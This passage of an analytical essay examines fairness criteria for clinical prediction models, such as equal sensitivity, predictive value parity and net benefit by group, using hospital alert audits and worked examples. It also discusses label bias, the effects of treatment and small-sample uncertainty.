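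This is a strong argument, but a sick patient gains nothing from an alert that everyone ignores. The patient's claim is therefore to effective sensitivity, meaning the share of sick patients who get an alert that clinicians act on.

### The fairness tree and scarce help

Pfohl and colleagues saw limited capacity as a reason to prefer predictive values or calibration. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), computer scientists who build models for public agencies, drew the opposite conclusion in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They argue that when a programme can help only a few of the people in need, fairness usually means equal sensitivity, which they call recall, so that people in need have the same chance of help in every group.

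Their research group had earlier given different advice. Ghani and Rodolfa helped to develop Aequitas, free software that checks models for bias, and a decision guide called the fairness tree. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) present both in *Aequitas*. They explain that users of the tree should worry about missed cases if an intervention will help people, and about false alarms if it will hurt them.

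They then audit a model for a US city that wanted to offer preventive help to 150 of about 400,000 people with repeated contact with the criminal justice system. For such a small programme, they reject equal false-negative rates, which would mean equal sensitivity, and choose equal false omission rates. The false omission rate is the share of unselected people who turn out to need help, or one minus NPV. The 2018 advice in this case was therefore to equalise NPV, which is one half of predictive value parity.

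Saleiro and colleagues barely explain the choice, but one reason may be that false-negative rates can hide large differences between groups when a model selects so few people. About 4.4% of the 400,000, or 17,600 people, would offend again. About 110 of the 150 people selected (73%) would do so, which gives the model a sensitivity of 0.6%. If sensitivity were 0.8% in one group and 0.4% in another, people who would offend again would be twice as likely to get help in the first group. Yet the false-negative rates would be 99.2% and 99.6%, which look almost equal. Rodolfa and colleagues avoid this problem by using the ratio of the groups' sensitivities.

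The false omission rate has a worse problem. Selecting 150 people out of 400,000 hardly changes who is left, so each group's rate is almost identical to its base rate. The audit found 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people. Its other figures imply that the data covered about 90,000 African Americans. Even if all 150 places had gone to African Americans who would otherwise have reoffended, their rate would have fallen by little more than a tenth of a percentage point, so no choice of 150 people could have made the two groups' rates equal.

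By 2023 the guide again focused on missed cases among people in need. In the workshop slides *Determining Fairness Goals when Designing AI Systems*, Ghani, Rodolfa and Cheng (2023) match assistive programmes with equal false-negative rates. They add that the tree is a starting point for discussion and not "the answer". A programme administrator worried about wasted money may care most about false positives, while the people affected care most about being missed. In *What is the Fairness Tree?*, Cheng advises users who cannot answer a question to try both branches and rank the definitions they reach. The tree can therefore help a hospital state its priorities but can't show that they are right.

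### What equal sensitivity costs

Lowering a group's threshold raises its sensitivity or leaves it unchanged. Rodolfa and colleagues use this property to find thresholds that equalise sensitivity while keeping the total number of people selected fixed. In Johnson County, Kansas, officials could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of going to jail. Without adjustment, sensitivity was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. Separate thresholds made it roughly equal, even in later data not used to set them.

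The team repeated the test on housing inspections in San Jose, school dropout in El Salvador and an education crowdfunding site. In all four settings, PPV among those selected changed by no more than one percentage point.

None of these projects involved hospital alerts, but the worked example gives a similar result. Suppose staff can act on 200 alerts, and the scores of sick and healthy patients follow the bell curves assumed earlier. The hospital can choose the 200 patients with the highest calibrated risks or set thresholds that equalise sensitivity.

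| | A, highest risks | B, highest risks | A, equal sensitivity | B, equal sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 144 | 56 | 126 | 74 |
| True alerts | 120 | 45 | 109 | 54 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 45% | 54% | 54% |
| PPV | 83% | 80% | 86% | 73% |
| Effective sensitivity if the response rate equals the PPV | 50% | 36% | 47% | 40% |

Equal sensitivity finds 163 sick patients instead of 165. The loss is small because the patients who swap places are all close to the threshold and have fairly similar risks. The gap in PPV widens from about three percentage points to 13, which worries people who fear dismissal bias. If clinicians respond in proportion to PPV, the gap in effective sensitivity is still only half as wide as before. But if they ignored alerts for every group with a PPV below 75%, equal sensitivity would leave B with no responses.

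Equal sensitivity can also take places away from a group that people expect it to help. *Case Study: Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions* (2020) describes a Los Angeles programme with 150 places. Equalising sensitivity within those places would have included fewer Black people than choosing the 150 people at highest risk. The alternative was to expand the programme to 218 places.

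### An HIV clinic that used both ideas

Ramachandran, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Analytics for Retention in Care in an Urban HIV Clinic*, built a model to predict which patients at a Chicago clinic would stop coming. The clinic could offer intensive support, such as a case manager, after about 10% of appointments, or 150 a year. The team therefore chose the model with a consistently high PPV among the top 10% by predicted risk. For gaps in care of six months, its PPV was 34.6%, compared with 17% for a model built on risk factors from earlier research and a base rate of 11.1%.

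To check fairness, the researchers looked at missed patients, because they judged that missing someone who is about to drop out does more harm than offering support to someone who would have stayed. This reasoning supports equal sensitivity, but like the 2018 audit, they measured the false omission rate, which is the share of patients predicted to stay who dropped out. It was 24% for Black patients and 25% for white patients.

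Those rates seem too high. If 11.1% of appointments preceded a gap and the model flagged about a third of those, only about 8.5% of the unflagged appointments should have preceded one. For what appears to be an earlier version of the same project, Saleiro and colleagues reported 7.2% and 8.6%, which fit that estimate much better. Neither paper gives numbers for sensitivity by race.

The models with the smallest racial gaps had a PPV 22% lower on average. If that is a relative difference, the clinic would have reached about 40 patients a year who were about to have a gap in care, instead of 52. This looks like a much larger loss than Rodolfa and colleagues found. But the HIV team compared whole models instead of adjusting one model's thresholds, and only 93 of its 713 patients were white, so a model's racial gap could easily look small or large by chance. Choosing models by that gap may have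 discarded good ones for no reason.

### Whether fairness requires equal error rates

Philosophers disagree about whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), argues that they are not, using an imaginary case. People in two rooms each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Room A has 12 coins with a 75% chance and eight with a 12.5% chance, while Room B has ten with a 60% chance and ten with a 40% chance.

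| Expected result | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

The predictor seems perfectly fair because it uses the best possible information about each person and ignores which room they are in. Yet its error rates differ between rooms even though the base rates are the same, so Hedden concludes that fairness does not require equal error rates. The example counts just as much against equal PPV, and against all the usual criteria except calibration within groups. Anyone who cites Hedden against equalised odds must therefore also give up equal PPV as a requirement of fairness, though not as a way to prevent dismissal.

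One can reply that the coin case leaves out a step, because patients do not carry labels showing their risk. Paulus and Kent point out that doctors cannot measure a patient's risk directly, as they can blood pressure. They can only estimate it from other people whom the model treats as similar, and different models may give the same patient very different risks. Unfairness can enter during this estimation, for example if a hospital collects less information about one group.

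Robert Long argues in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021) that equality of false-positive rates is morally irrelevant. A hospital example shows why someone might agree. Group B has 900 healthy patients and 90 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 10%. If the hospital admits another 900 plainly healthy people from B, none of whom triggers an alert, the rate falls to 5%, but nobody's treatment has changed. Sensitivity has the same weakness, because it rises if a group gains sick patients who are easy to detect. A defender of equal error rates can reply that a gap is still a good reason to look for a cause, even if the gap itself wrongs nobody.

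Deborah Hellman takes roughly that view in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that predictive values bear on what we should believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how we treat people. But she defends the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a measure, and she regards an unequal ratio as grounds for suspicion, not as unfairness in itself. In the original worked example the ratio is 2 in A (80/40) and 4.5 in B (90/20), so a model can satisfy equalised odds and still have a ratio she would find suspicious. Dismissal bias also blurs her distinction between belief and treatment, because what a nurse believes about an alert affects whether the patient gets any treatment.

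David Gray Grant goes further in *Equalized Odds is a Requirement of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). He defends a revised version of the criterion as part of procedural fairness, meaning fairness in how people make a decision, whatever its result. The criterion appeals to the intuition that two patients with sepsis should not have different chances of detection because of their race. An opponent will answer that nobody knows who has sepsis when the alert arrives, so a fair procedure can only follow the evidence. That answer is less convincing when the hospital chose what evidence to collect. If its model relies on a test that works badly in one group, following the evidence does not make the procedure fair.

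For hospital alerts, the arguments seem to support investigating the cause of a gap in sensitivity between groups more than they support closing every gap by moving thresholds. Moving thresholds may mean raising an alert about one patient but not about another at higher risk.

### When patients compete for the same help

Fairness criteria may not matter equally for every prediction. Paulus and Kent call a prediction polar if one end of the scale always leads to the decision the person wants. Loan applicants all want a good credit score, and patients waiting for an organ all want a high place on the list. Deciding whether to take a statin is non-polar, because a patient benefits from an accurate risk estimate whether it is high or low. Here Paulus and Kent think it is enough to remove errors that affect one group more than another. Disputes over fairness arise from polar predictions, because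 a decision that benefits one patient harms another.

The same calculation can guide a patient's own treatment and help decide who gets a scarce resource. Doctors use estimates of kidney function to set drug doses, where accuracy serves everyone, and to rank patients for transplants, where they compete. The role of a sepsis alert similarly depends on whether nurses have time for every patient. If they do, the alert mainly helps them decide who needs tests and antibiotics, which have their own risks. If they don't, a higher predicted risk brings a patient attention that someone else loses.

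Limited capacity therefore makes a prediction polar and creates the competing claims that lead people to care about equal sensitivity. Paulus and Kent add that using race to allocate scarce care raises serious ethical concerns even when it makes predictions more accurate. This is a problem for supporters of either measure, because setting separate thresholds by race is the simplest way to equalise it.

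### Net benefit by group

Net benefit (true positives minus weighted false positives) can be calculated from a group's sensitivity, specificity and base rate:

- Net benefit = sensitivity × *p* − (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*) × *w*

Here *p* is the base rate and *w* is the odds at the threshold. At a 20% threshold *w* is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so four false alarms cancel out one true alert. For the worked example:

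- Group A: 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.14
- Group B: 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.0575

Per 100 patients, the model does as much good in A as finding 14 sick patients with no false alarms, and in B as much as finding about six. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, so the whole gap comes from the base rates. A perfect model would have a net benefit equal to the base rate, 0.20 in A and 0.10 in B. The model achieves 70% of that maximum in A and 57.5% in B, so comparing each group with its own maximum removes only part of the gap. The rest remains because B has more healthy patients who can cause false alarms and fewer sick patients whose detection can offset them.

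Requiring equal net benefit would make little sense here. Even a perfect model could not bring B up to 0.14, so the hospital could equalize the groups only by making A worse off. It is more useful to ask whether the model does more good than harm in each group, and whether another model or threshold would do better for that group.

Matos and colleagues describe a study that did this for models predicting type 2 diabetes in 477,558 people in Britain. The researchers set the threshold for referral to a lifestyle programme at 15%. Models that included ethnicity had a higher net benefit for Asian and Black people than the model without it.

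Net benefit also measures the loss from equalizing PPV. Raising B's threshold until its PPV matches A's leaves 62 true and 31 false alerts per 1,000 patients. Net benefit falls from 0.0575 to about 0.054, a modest loss equivalent to finding about three fewer patients per 1,000.

### How reviewers rate the criteria

Matos and colleagues sorted the 63 fairness metrics they collected into three grades: recommended under certain conditions, use with caution, and inadvisable. Their verdicts on the main criteria are:

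| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Equal PPV and equal NPV, reported together | Use with caution |
| Equal true-positive and false-positive rates, reported together | Use with caution |
| Equalised odds as a single metric | Inadvisable |
| Equal calibration | Desirable in principle, but loosely defined, so use with caution |
| Net benefit by group | Recommended if there is a clear clinical rationale |

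Matos and colleagues object to equalised odds mainly because it combines two quantities and is hard to interpret. They give the same low grade to "conditional use accuracy equality", which combines equal PPV and equal NPV into one metric, so full predictive value parity rates no better than equalised odds in their assessment. For both metrics, they advise reporting the two quantities separately and warn that the threshold used to calculate them is often arbitrary.

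Matos and colleagues want a calibration plot for each group, alongside a measure of how well the model ranks patients. Net benefit by group was the only metric they found that explicitly measures clinical usefulness, and they say it needs more testing. The grades are the reviewers' judgements, not experimental results. They also doubt that parity should be the goal, and suggest a minimum acceptable performance for every group.

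### When equal sensitivity does not change outcomes

Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, tested whether a fairer prediction leads to fairer results for patients. They studied UTICalc, which estimates the risk of a urinary infection in young children with a fever. At a risk of 2% or more, it recommends collecting urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The original version used race, which a later version replaced with the child's history of urinary infections and the length of the fever.

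The new version cut the gap in sensitivity between Black and other children from 44 percentage points to 14. Of 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and seven lost one. Of 180 other children, eight gained one and 35 lost one.

Anderson and colleagues then built a decision tree covering the catheter, the urine test, antibiotics and drug resistance. They gave each possible result a utility between 0 and 1 and calculated the average for each group. The racial gap in average utility fell from about 0.015 to 0.007, but the change was not statistically significant. They concluded that equalising sensitivity had not made outcomes fairer.

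The general point is sound, because a change in who gets an alert matters only if it changes what happens to patients. But this study is weak evidence that nothing changed. The gap roughly halved, and a test on fewer than 300 children could easily miss a real improvement. The utilities were based on medical charges and left out pain and lasting harm. A catheter cost about $24 and raised the charge for the emergency visit from $900 to $1,300, while a missed infection cost a second visit and a course of antibiotics. The study also calculated outcomes from predicted probabilities instead of recording what happened to the children.

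### Adding the clinician's response

Anderson and colleagues note that clinicians do not always follow a model's advice, but they assume in their decision tree that clinicians take the option with the highest expected utility. The other criteria also ignore how clinicians actually respond. Equal sensitivity, equal PPV and calibration compare predictions with patients' conditions, and the usual formula for net benefit assumes that staff act on every alert. The scheme that Matos and colleagues use to classify metrics includes the patient's data, group and outcome and the model's risk and threshold, but not what the clinician does.

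Net benefit can include the response with a small change:

- Net benefit after response = sensitivity × *p* × response rate to true alerts − (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*) × response rate to false alerts × *w*

The first part, before the minus sign, is effective sensitivity multiplied by the base rate. For group B, still with a weight of 0.25, the formula gives these results per 1,000 patients:

| Clinicians' response in group B | Original threshold | Threshold raised to match A's PPV |
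|---|---|---|
| Act on every alert | 57.5 | 54.3 |
| Act on 70% of alerts | 40.3 | 38.0 |
| Act in proportion to PPV | 27.1 | 36.2 |

Raising the threshold slightly reduces B's net benefit if clinicians respond at a fixed rate, but increases it by about a third if they respond in proportion to PPV. This gain is proportionally larger than the rise in effective sensitivity from 38% to 41%, because staff also waste fewer responses on false alarms. Much of the gain would disappear with a lower weight on false alarms, and the weight used here is probably too high for a quick bedside check.

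A hospital could choose between thresholds this way if it knew how often clinicians act on true and false alerts in each group. It would have to measure these rates on its own wards, because the two rules in the table that account for dismissal lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

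## Predictive values measured in hospitals and when they mislead

A hospital can only equalise the predictive values it measures, and it measures them from its own records. The records show whether doctors diagnosed sepsis or moved a patient to intensive care, which is not always the same as whether the patient was sick. Smaller groups also often have too few patients to tell a real difference between groups from chance.

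Many models in use have hardly been checked for bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* covers four common models that predict readmission within 30 days, which had been available for more than a decade with little or no such evaluation. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Unequal outcomes*, nearly 75% of the studies in a review by Michael Colacci and colleagues reported bias, mostly against disadvantaged groups. The significance of that figure depends on how each study defined bias, because a model can look biased against a group on one measure and in its favour on another.

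### The Epic sepsis model at four health systems

Like Tuttle and colleagues in Boston, Wong and colleagues measured the updated Epic sepsis model's results both per hospital visit and per score. The table gives the PPV per visit, the number of high scores for each case of sepsis within the next 12 hours, and rates of recorded sepsis calculated from the study's patient counts.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
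|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Scores above the threshold for each case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Recorded sepsis, white patients | 4.5% | 6.8% | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Recorded sepsis, Black patients | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.3% |

The update is still a clear improvement. At the same 60% sensitivity, the first version had a PPV of only 7% to 14%. A 2021 study cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a PPV of 12% at 33% sensitivity.

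Wong and colleagues also simulated a rule that suppresses further alerts about a patient for eight hours after each one. The rule cut the number of alerts substantially, but the PPV stayed low. Such a rule may relieve overload, but it gives nurses little reason to trust the remaining alerts.

Their fairness audit compared each group's rate of sepsis, its typical scores and how well the model ranked its patients. It did not compare PPV, but the recorded rates suggest a gap is likely. At every system, sepsis was 1.6 to 2.2 times as common in white patients as in Black patients. If the model had the same sensitivity and specificity for both groups at MetroHealth, its PPV would be about 26% for white patients and 16% for Black patients. A nurse would need to learn the outcomes of about 120 alerts in each group to distinguish a gap that wide from chance.

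### Two criteria and one deterioration index

Epic also sells a Deterioration Index, which hundreds of hospitals use. In *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) ran the index for five months in eight hospitals in the American Midwest without showing clinicians the scores. They counted a patient as deteriorating if the patient needed a ventilator, went to intensive care or died, which happened in about 10% of hospital stays. They divided each group's PPV and sensitivity by those of a reference group, so a ratio of 1 means equal performance.

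| Group (reference group) | PPV ratio | Sensitivity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients (white patients) | 0.97 | 1.21 |
| Patients under 60 (60 and over) | 1.56 | 0.56 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native patients (white patients) | Close to 1 or slightly lower | 0.64 |

The index has an unusually high PPV for patients under 60, but its sensitivity is lowest for them because it catches little more than half as large a share of those who deteriorate.

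The same change in threshold can nevertheless improve fairness by both criteria. If the hospital lowered the threshold for patients under 60, it would catch more of them and their alerts would become less reliable, which would move both ratios towards 1. Raising the threshold slightly for Black patients would also move both ratios towards 1, but the hospital would then miss more of them. The criteria conflict for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. The index misses more of them, and their alerts are no more reliable than anyone else's, so they need a more accurate model, because a lower threshold would raise sensitivity but reduce PPV.

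Byrd and colleagues also added the PPV and sensitivity ratios to a third ratio, which measures how well the index ranks patients. This sum hides the problem with age. The third ratio was above 1 for patients under 60, so their total is more than 3.12, compared with 3 for the reference group. Patients under 60 appear better off than older patients because the sum lets reliable alerts offset missed cases.

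The results for the smallest groups are uncertain. Only 33 American Indian or Alaska Native patients deteriorated. If the index caught, for example, 30% of the white patients who deteriorated, a ratio of 0.64 would mean it caught about six of the 33 instead of ten. A difference of four patients could easily be due to chance, and Byrd and colleagues call their comparisons between groups exploratory.

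### What happened after alerts in Toronto

Colacci and colleagues (2025) examined care as well as predictions in their study of CHARTwatch, the early-warning system in Toronto. They compared a period before its launch with late 2020 to mid-2022. Sensitivity was broadly similar by age, sex, homelessness and type of neighbourhood. Specificity was lower for the oldest patients, so a larger share of those who stayed stable triggered alerts. Alerts about the oldest patients may still have been as reliable as alerts about younger ones if the oldest patients died or went to intensive care more often.

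Staff recorded vital signs more often in every group after the launch, and prescribed more antibiotics. The share of homeless patients with a new code status order, which records whether a patient wants resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, while other patients saw no significant change. Staff may have begun to hold conversations they had previously neglected. But an order alone doesn't show whether the conversation went well or whether the patient wanted less treatment.

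Deaths outside palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall, and no group differed significantly. This was a before-and-after comparison, and *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that such studies can't separate a model's effect from existing trends. The team also lacked reliable data on race and had no data on how clinicians engaged with the alerts, so dismissal could have differed between groups without being detected.

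### How little a small audit can rule out

*P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that predicts emergencies such as cardiac arrest in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia. The model ran silently for 90 days and detected 73% of 99 emergencies at least an hour in advance. Its sensitivity was 83% for white children and 57% for Black children. The paper nevertheless reports that the model "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups", because no difference was statistically significant.

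The gap in sensitivity between Black and white children had a P value of 0.07. If the model were equally sensitive for both groups, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The result misses the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance, but that does not show that the model is equally sensitive for both groups.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies. Here the interval ran from 72% to 93% for white children and from 33% to 81% for Black children. Together, these margins put the gap between roughly zero and 50 percentage points, which is too wide a range for the audit to be evidence of fairness.

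It is not strong evidence of bias either. Tweedy and colleagues made five comparisons, by sex, race, ethnicity and insurance. If there were no real differences, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one of five independent comparisons had a P value of 0.07 or lower. An earlier test of the model on patients from 2021 and 2022 found no bias by sex, race or ethnicity. Some children also had several emergencies, which are not fully independent evidence.

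The underlying problem is that the study had low statistical power (the chance of detecting a real gap), because only 15 Black children and 29 white children had an emergency. If the true sensitivities were 83% and 57%, a study with 40 emergencies among white children and 20 among Black children would find a significant difference only about half the time. To have an 80% chance, it would need about 50 emergencies in each group. Detecting a gap between 80% and 70% with the same 80% chance would take about 290 in each group, and a gap of that size would still matter a great deal to patients. At 20 emergencies every three months, the smaller group would take more than three years to reach that number. Tweedy and colleagues acknowledge the low power and call for longer monitoring.

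Frequent checks on small groups can raise false alarms. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes software that records each use of a medical model. One of the models predicts organ failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. For circulatory failure, it ranked a random patient who later developed the condition above a random patient who didn't 87% of the time among men and 81% among women. In one 18-day period the gap widened to 31 percentage points and set off a warning, then shrank again. The team suspects that small numbers caused the jump, which seems right, since the unit admitted only about ten women in a typical 18-day period.

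The same uncertainty affects any attempt to equalise PPV. If eight of 40 alerts about a group are true, the measured PPV is 20%, but the true PPV could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 35%. A hospital that adjusted the group's threshold to remove a five-point gap would mostly be responding to noise. It should decide before the audit how large a gap it could tolerate, then check whether the confidence interval for the measured gap excludes anything larger.

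### When doctors miss the diagnosis

More data will not help if the recorded outcome is wrong. Computer scientists call this outcome the label, and label bias means that labels are systematically less accurate for some groups. If doctors fail to diagnose a sick patient, a correct alert about that patient is counted as a false alarm.

Group B of the worked example has 80 true and 90 false alerts. The table shows what an auditor would measure in this group if doctors diagnosed only some of the 100 sick patients.

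| | All cases recorded | 70% of cases recorded | 90% of alerted and 50% of other cases recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 100 | 70 | 82 |
| Measured PPV | 47% | 33% | 42% |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 88% |
| Measured false-positive rate | 10% | 12% | 11% |

If doctors miss cases at random, measured PPV is much too low, while sensitivity is unaffected because the missed patients drop out of its numerator and denominator in the same proportion. This is an advantage of error rates. But an alert often prompts the test that leads to the diagnosis, as in the last column. The patients the model missed are then the least likely to be recorded as cases, so its measured sensitivity is too high.

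Now suppose a group C is identical to B except that doctors record only 70% of its cases. The alerts are equally reliable in both groups, but the hospital measures a PPV of 33% in C and 47% in B. To close this gap, which exists only in the records, the hospital would have to raise C's threshold until about two thirds of C's alerts were correct. As when it raised B's threshold earlier, 18 of every 100 sick patients would lose their alerts, this time in a group whose illnesses doctors already overlook. Calibrating to the records would also hurt C, because it would treat C's base rate as 7% instead of 10%.

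This concern applies to sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, and the patient showed signs of organ damage. They note that this leaves out untreated sepsis. The lower sepsis rates among Black patients at all four systems may be real. For example, Black patients may have been younger or come to the emergency department more often with minor problems. But doctors may also have missed more of their sepsis, and the published counts aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

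Sometimes designers choose a label that measures the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra help. It predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

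An audit based on costs would have missed the problem because, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes, the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. Equal calibration, PPV or sensitivity for high costs would not have protected against the bias. Equal sensitivity, for example, would have meant identifying the same share of expensive patients in each group. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a better label that combined costs with chronic illnesses, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

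Even with accurate records, the PPV an auditor calculates can differ from the one clinicians experience. Noori and colleagues examined 33 alerts about one tetanus patient in Ho Chi Minh City. Clinicians confirmed eight (24%) at the time. Another five, which they had dismissed or marked as uncertain, came in the six hours before the patient's disease became severe, so later events supported 13 (39%). One patient is weak evidence, but clinicians who never reviewed these alerts afterward would have underestimated how often they were correct.

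### When treatment works

A successful response can also make a true alert look false. Suppose a model raises alerts about 100 patients, of whom 50 would deteriorate without treatment. Staff respond to every alert and prevent 20 of the 50 deteriorations. The records then show 30 true alerts, a PPV of 30%. In a second group, exactly like the first, staff ignore every alert. All 50 patients deteriorate, and the measured PPV is 50%. In general:

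- Measured PPV = PPV without treatment × (1 − response rate × share of deteriorations that a response prevents)

The neglected group appears to have the better alerts. If the hospital required equal PPV, it might raise the threshold for the first group, where the system works, or lower it for the neglected group, where more alerts would achieve nothing.

Treatment also distorts measured error rates. Suppose that in each group, ten more patients deteriorate without an alert. Without treatment, the model's sensitivity is 50 out of 60, or 83%. In the group that receives treatment, only 40 patients deteriorate, 30 of them with alerts, so measured sensitivity drops to 75%. The false-positive rate rises because the 20 patients whom staff saved count as false alarms.

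Clinicians may be misled in the same way. If nurses judge alerts only by what happens to patients, they will come to see the alerts as unreliable when good care prevents deterioration. As they respond less, more patients will deteriorate and the alerts will seem reliable again. In this example, if nurses responded at a rate equal to the PPV they observed, both figures would settle at about 42%. Nurses who know that a patient improved because of treatment would not make this mistake.

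The size of the effect depends on how much harm staff can prevent. Byrd and colleagues reviewed a sample of 43 deteriorations and judged 39 clearly not preventable or unlikely to have been. If a response prevents about 9% of deteriorations, a PPV of 50% falls only to about 45%. By contrast, *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* mentions preliminary results from a randomised trial in which an early-warning system reduced deaths by 35.6%. A reduction of that size among alerted patients would lower a PPV for death from 30% to about 19%, even though the model would be no worse.

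Alerts can also inflate the measured predictive value if clinicians' own decisions are part of the outcome. A CHARTwatch alert may persuade a doctor to send a patient to intensive care who would otherwise have stayed on the ward, and the transfer then makes the alert count as true. A sepsis alert may lead staff to order the culture and antibiotics that the definition of sepsis requires. In the Bern unit, the chance of a test for lactate, which can signal failing circulation, was 74% in the four hours after an alarm and 60% in comparison periods. Noori and colleagues caution that doctors may have noticed the deterioration themselves and ordered the test regardless of the alarm.

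Wong and colleagues accept that alerts may have inflated the sepsis model's measured accuracy, but they find it reassuring that recorded sepsis did not become more common after the new version arrived. However, all four systems had already been using alerts from the old version. The steady rate therefore suggests that switching versions changed little, but it doesn't show how much alerts from either version affect how often sepsis is recorded.

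Calibration to recorded outcomes can also mislead when those outcomes depended on treatment. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One algorithm learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because doctors often sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home.

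Tal argues that doctors usually want to know what would happen if everyone received the same care, whereas records show what happened under the care each patient got. Better record-keeping can't remove this difference. If one group receives better treatment than another, a model that is perfectly calibrated for both groups may give the better-treated group risk estimates that are too low for deciding who needs that treatment.

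### When nobody observes the outcome

Earlier decisions keep some outcomes out of the records. Liu, Schechtman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions*, call the result censoring bias. A hospital can see whether a patient who went home on day three was readmitted, but not whether the same patient would have been readmitted after staying until day six. If it always sends one group home early, it has no data on whether longer stays would help that group. A model trained on these records may misestimate the group's risk and lead to more early discharges, which produce more of the same data.

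In simulations based partly on data from a real hospital, Liu and colleagues found that this cycle can persist when the hospital discharges patients according to a fixed risk threshold. They propose discharging patients in order of priority until the number remaining reaches a target. Some patients then stay longer on quiet days and some leave sooner on busy days, so over time the hospital observes outcomes for every type of patient at many lengths of stay. Limited capacity, usually an obstacle to fairness, therefore makes the data more varied. Compared with existing policies, this approach reduced the error in the model's estimates by 24% to 25% and differences between groups in readmission costs by 38% to 63%. It hasn't yet been tried on real patients, and the proof that it removes the bias assumes that the model has the right mathematical form.

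Unequal testing can leave a similar gap in the records for alerts. Suppose each of two groups has 100 alerted patients, half of whom have a condition that only a laboratory test can reveal. Staff test 90 patients in the first group and 50 in the second, chosen at random, and find 45 and 25 cases. If the hospital counts untested patients as healthy, it will measure PPVs of 45% and 25% for equally reliable alerts. Staff will then seem justified in dismissing the second group's alerts more often, because that group has the lower measured PPV. This is the opposite of the treatment example, in which the neglected patients visibly deteriorated.

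If the hospital counted only the patients it tested, it would get the correct 50% in both groups here. In practice, staff tend to test the patients who look sickest, so the result would probably be too high, most of all in the group with the fewest tests.

A lack of tests can prevent alerts as well as hide outcomes. According to *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, a sepsis model may predict a low risk because a patient has had few tests, which may then lead the doctor to delay testing further. Similarly, among patients who would have circulatory failure within eight hours, the Bern model's average predicted risk fell from 18% to 1% as the age of their last lactate result rose from under two hours to over 22. An earlier evaluation found only a minor effect, but it excluded many of the moments when measurements were missing.

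If doctors test one group less, the model may miss more of that group's sick patients, and some of them will never be diagnosed. These undiagnosed cases can especially distort estimates of sensitivity, which require a count of all sick patients, including those nobody noticed. PPV depends only on patients with alerts, so the hospital at least knows whom to test to measure it.

### Checking the figures before changing a threshold

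Running the model silently before launch, as Byrd and colleagues and Tweedy and colleagues did, removes the effect of clinicians' responses to its alerts. It does not correct for missed diagnoses or the effects of ordinary care, so a hospital should also have reviewers read a random sample of charts from each group, and should prefer outcomes that do not depend on a clinician's decision to test or transfer the patient.

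After launch, the hospital needs two versions of PPV. The first is an estimate of the share of flagged patients who would deteriorate without a response, which shows which patients an alert could help. The second is the share of alerts that seem true to staff, which helps the hospital judge whether they are likely to lose trust in the alerts. The second can be low because treatment works, so adjusting thresholds to equalise it across groups could deprive patients of useful alerts. Telling nurses which patients recovered because of their response would be safer.

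Checking PPV by chart review is far easier than checking sensitivity. In group B, a reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen charts of patients with alerts would find about 47 sick patients. In 100 charts of patients without alerts, the reviewer would find only two or three sick patients the model had missed, and would need to read about 2,000 charts to find 50.
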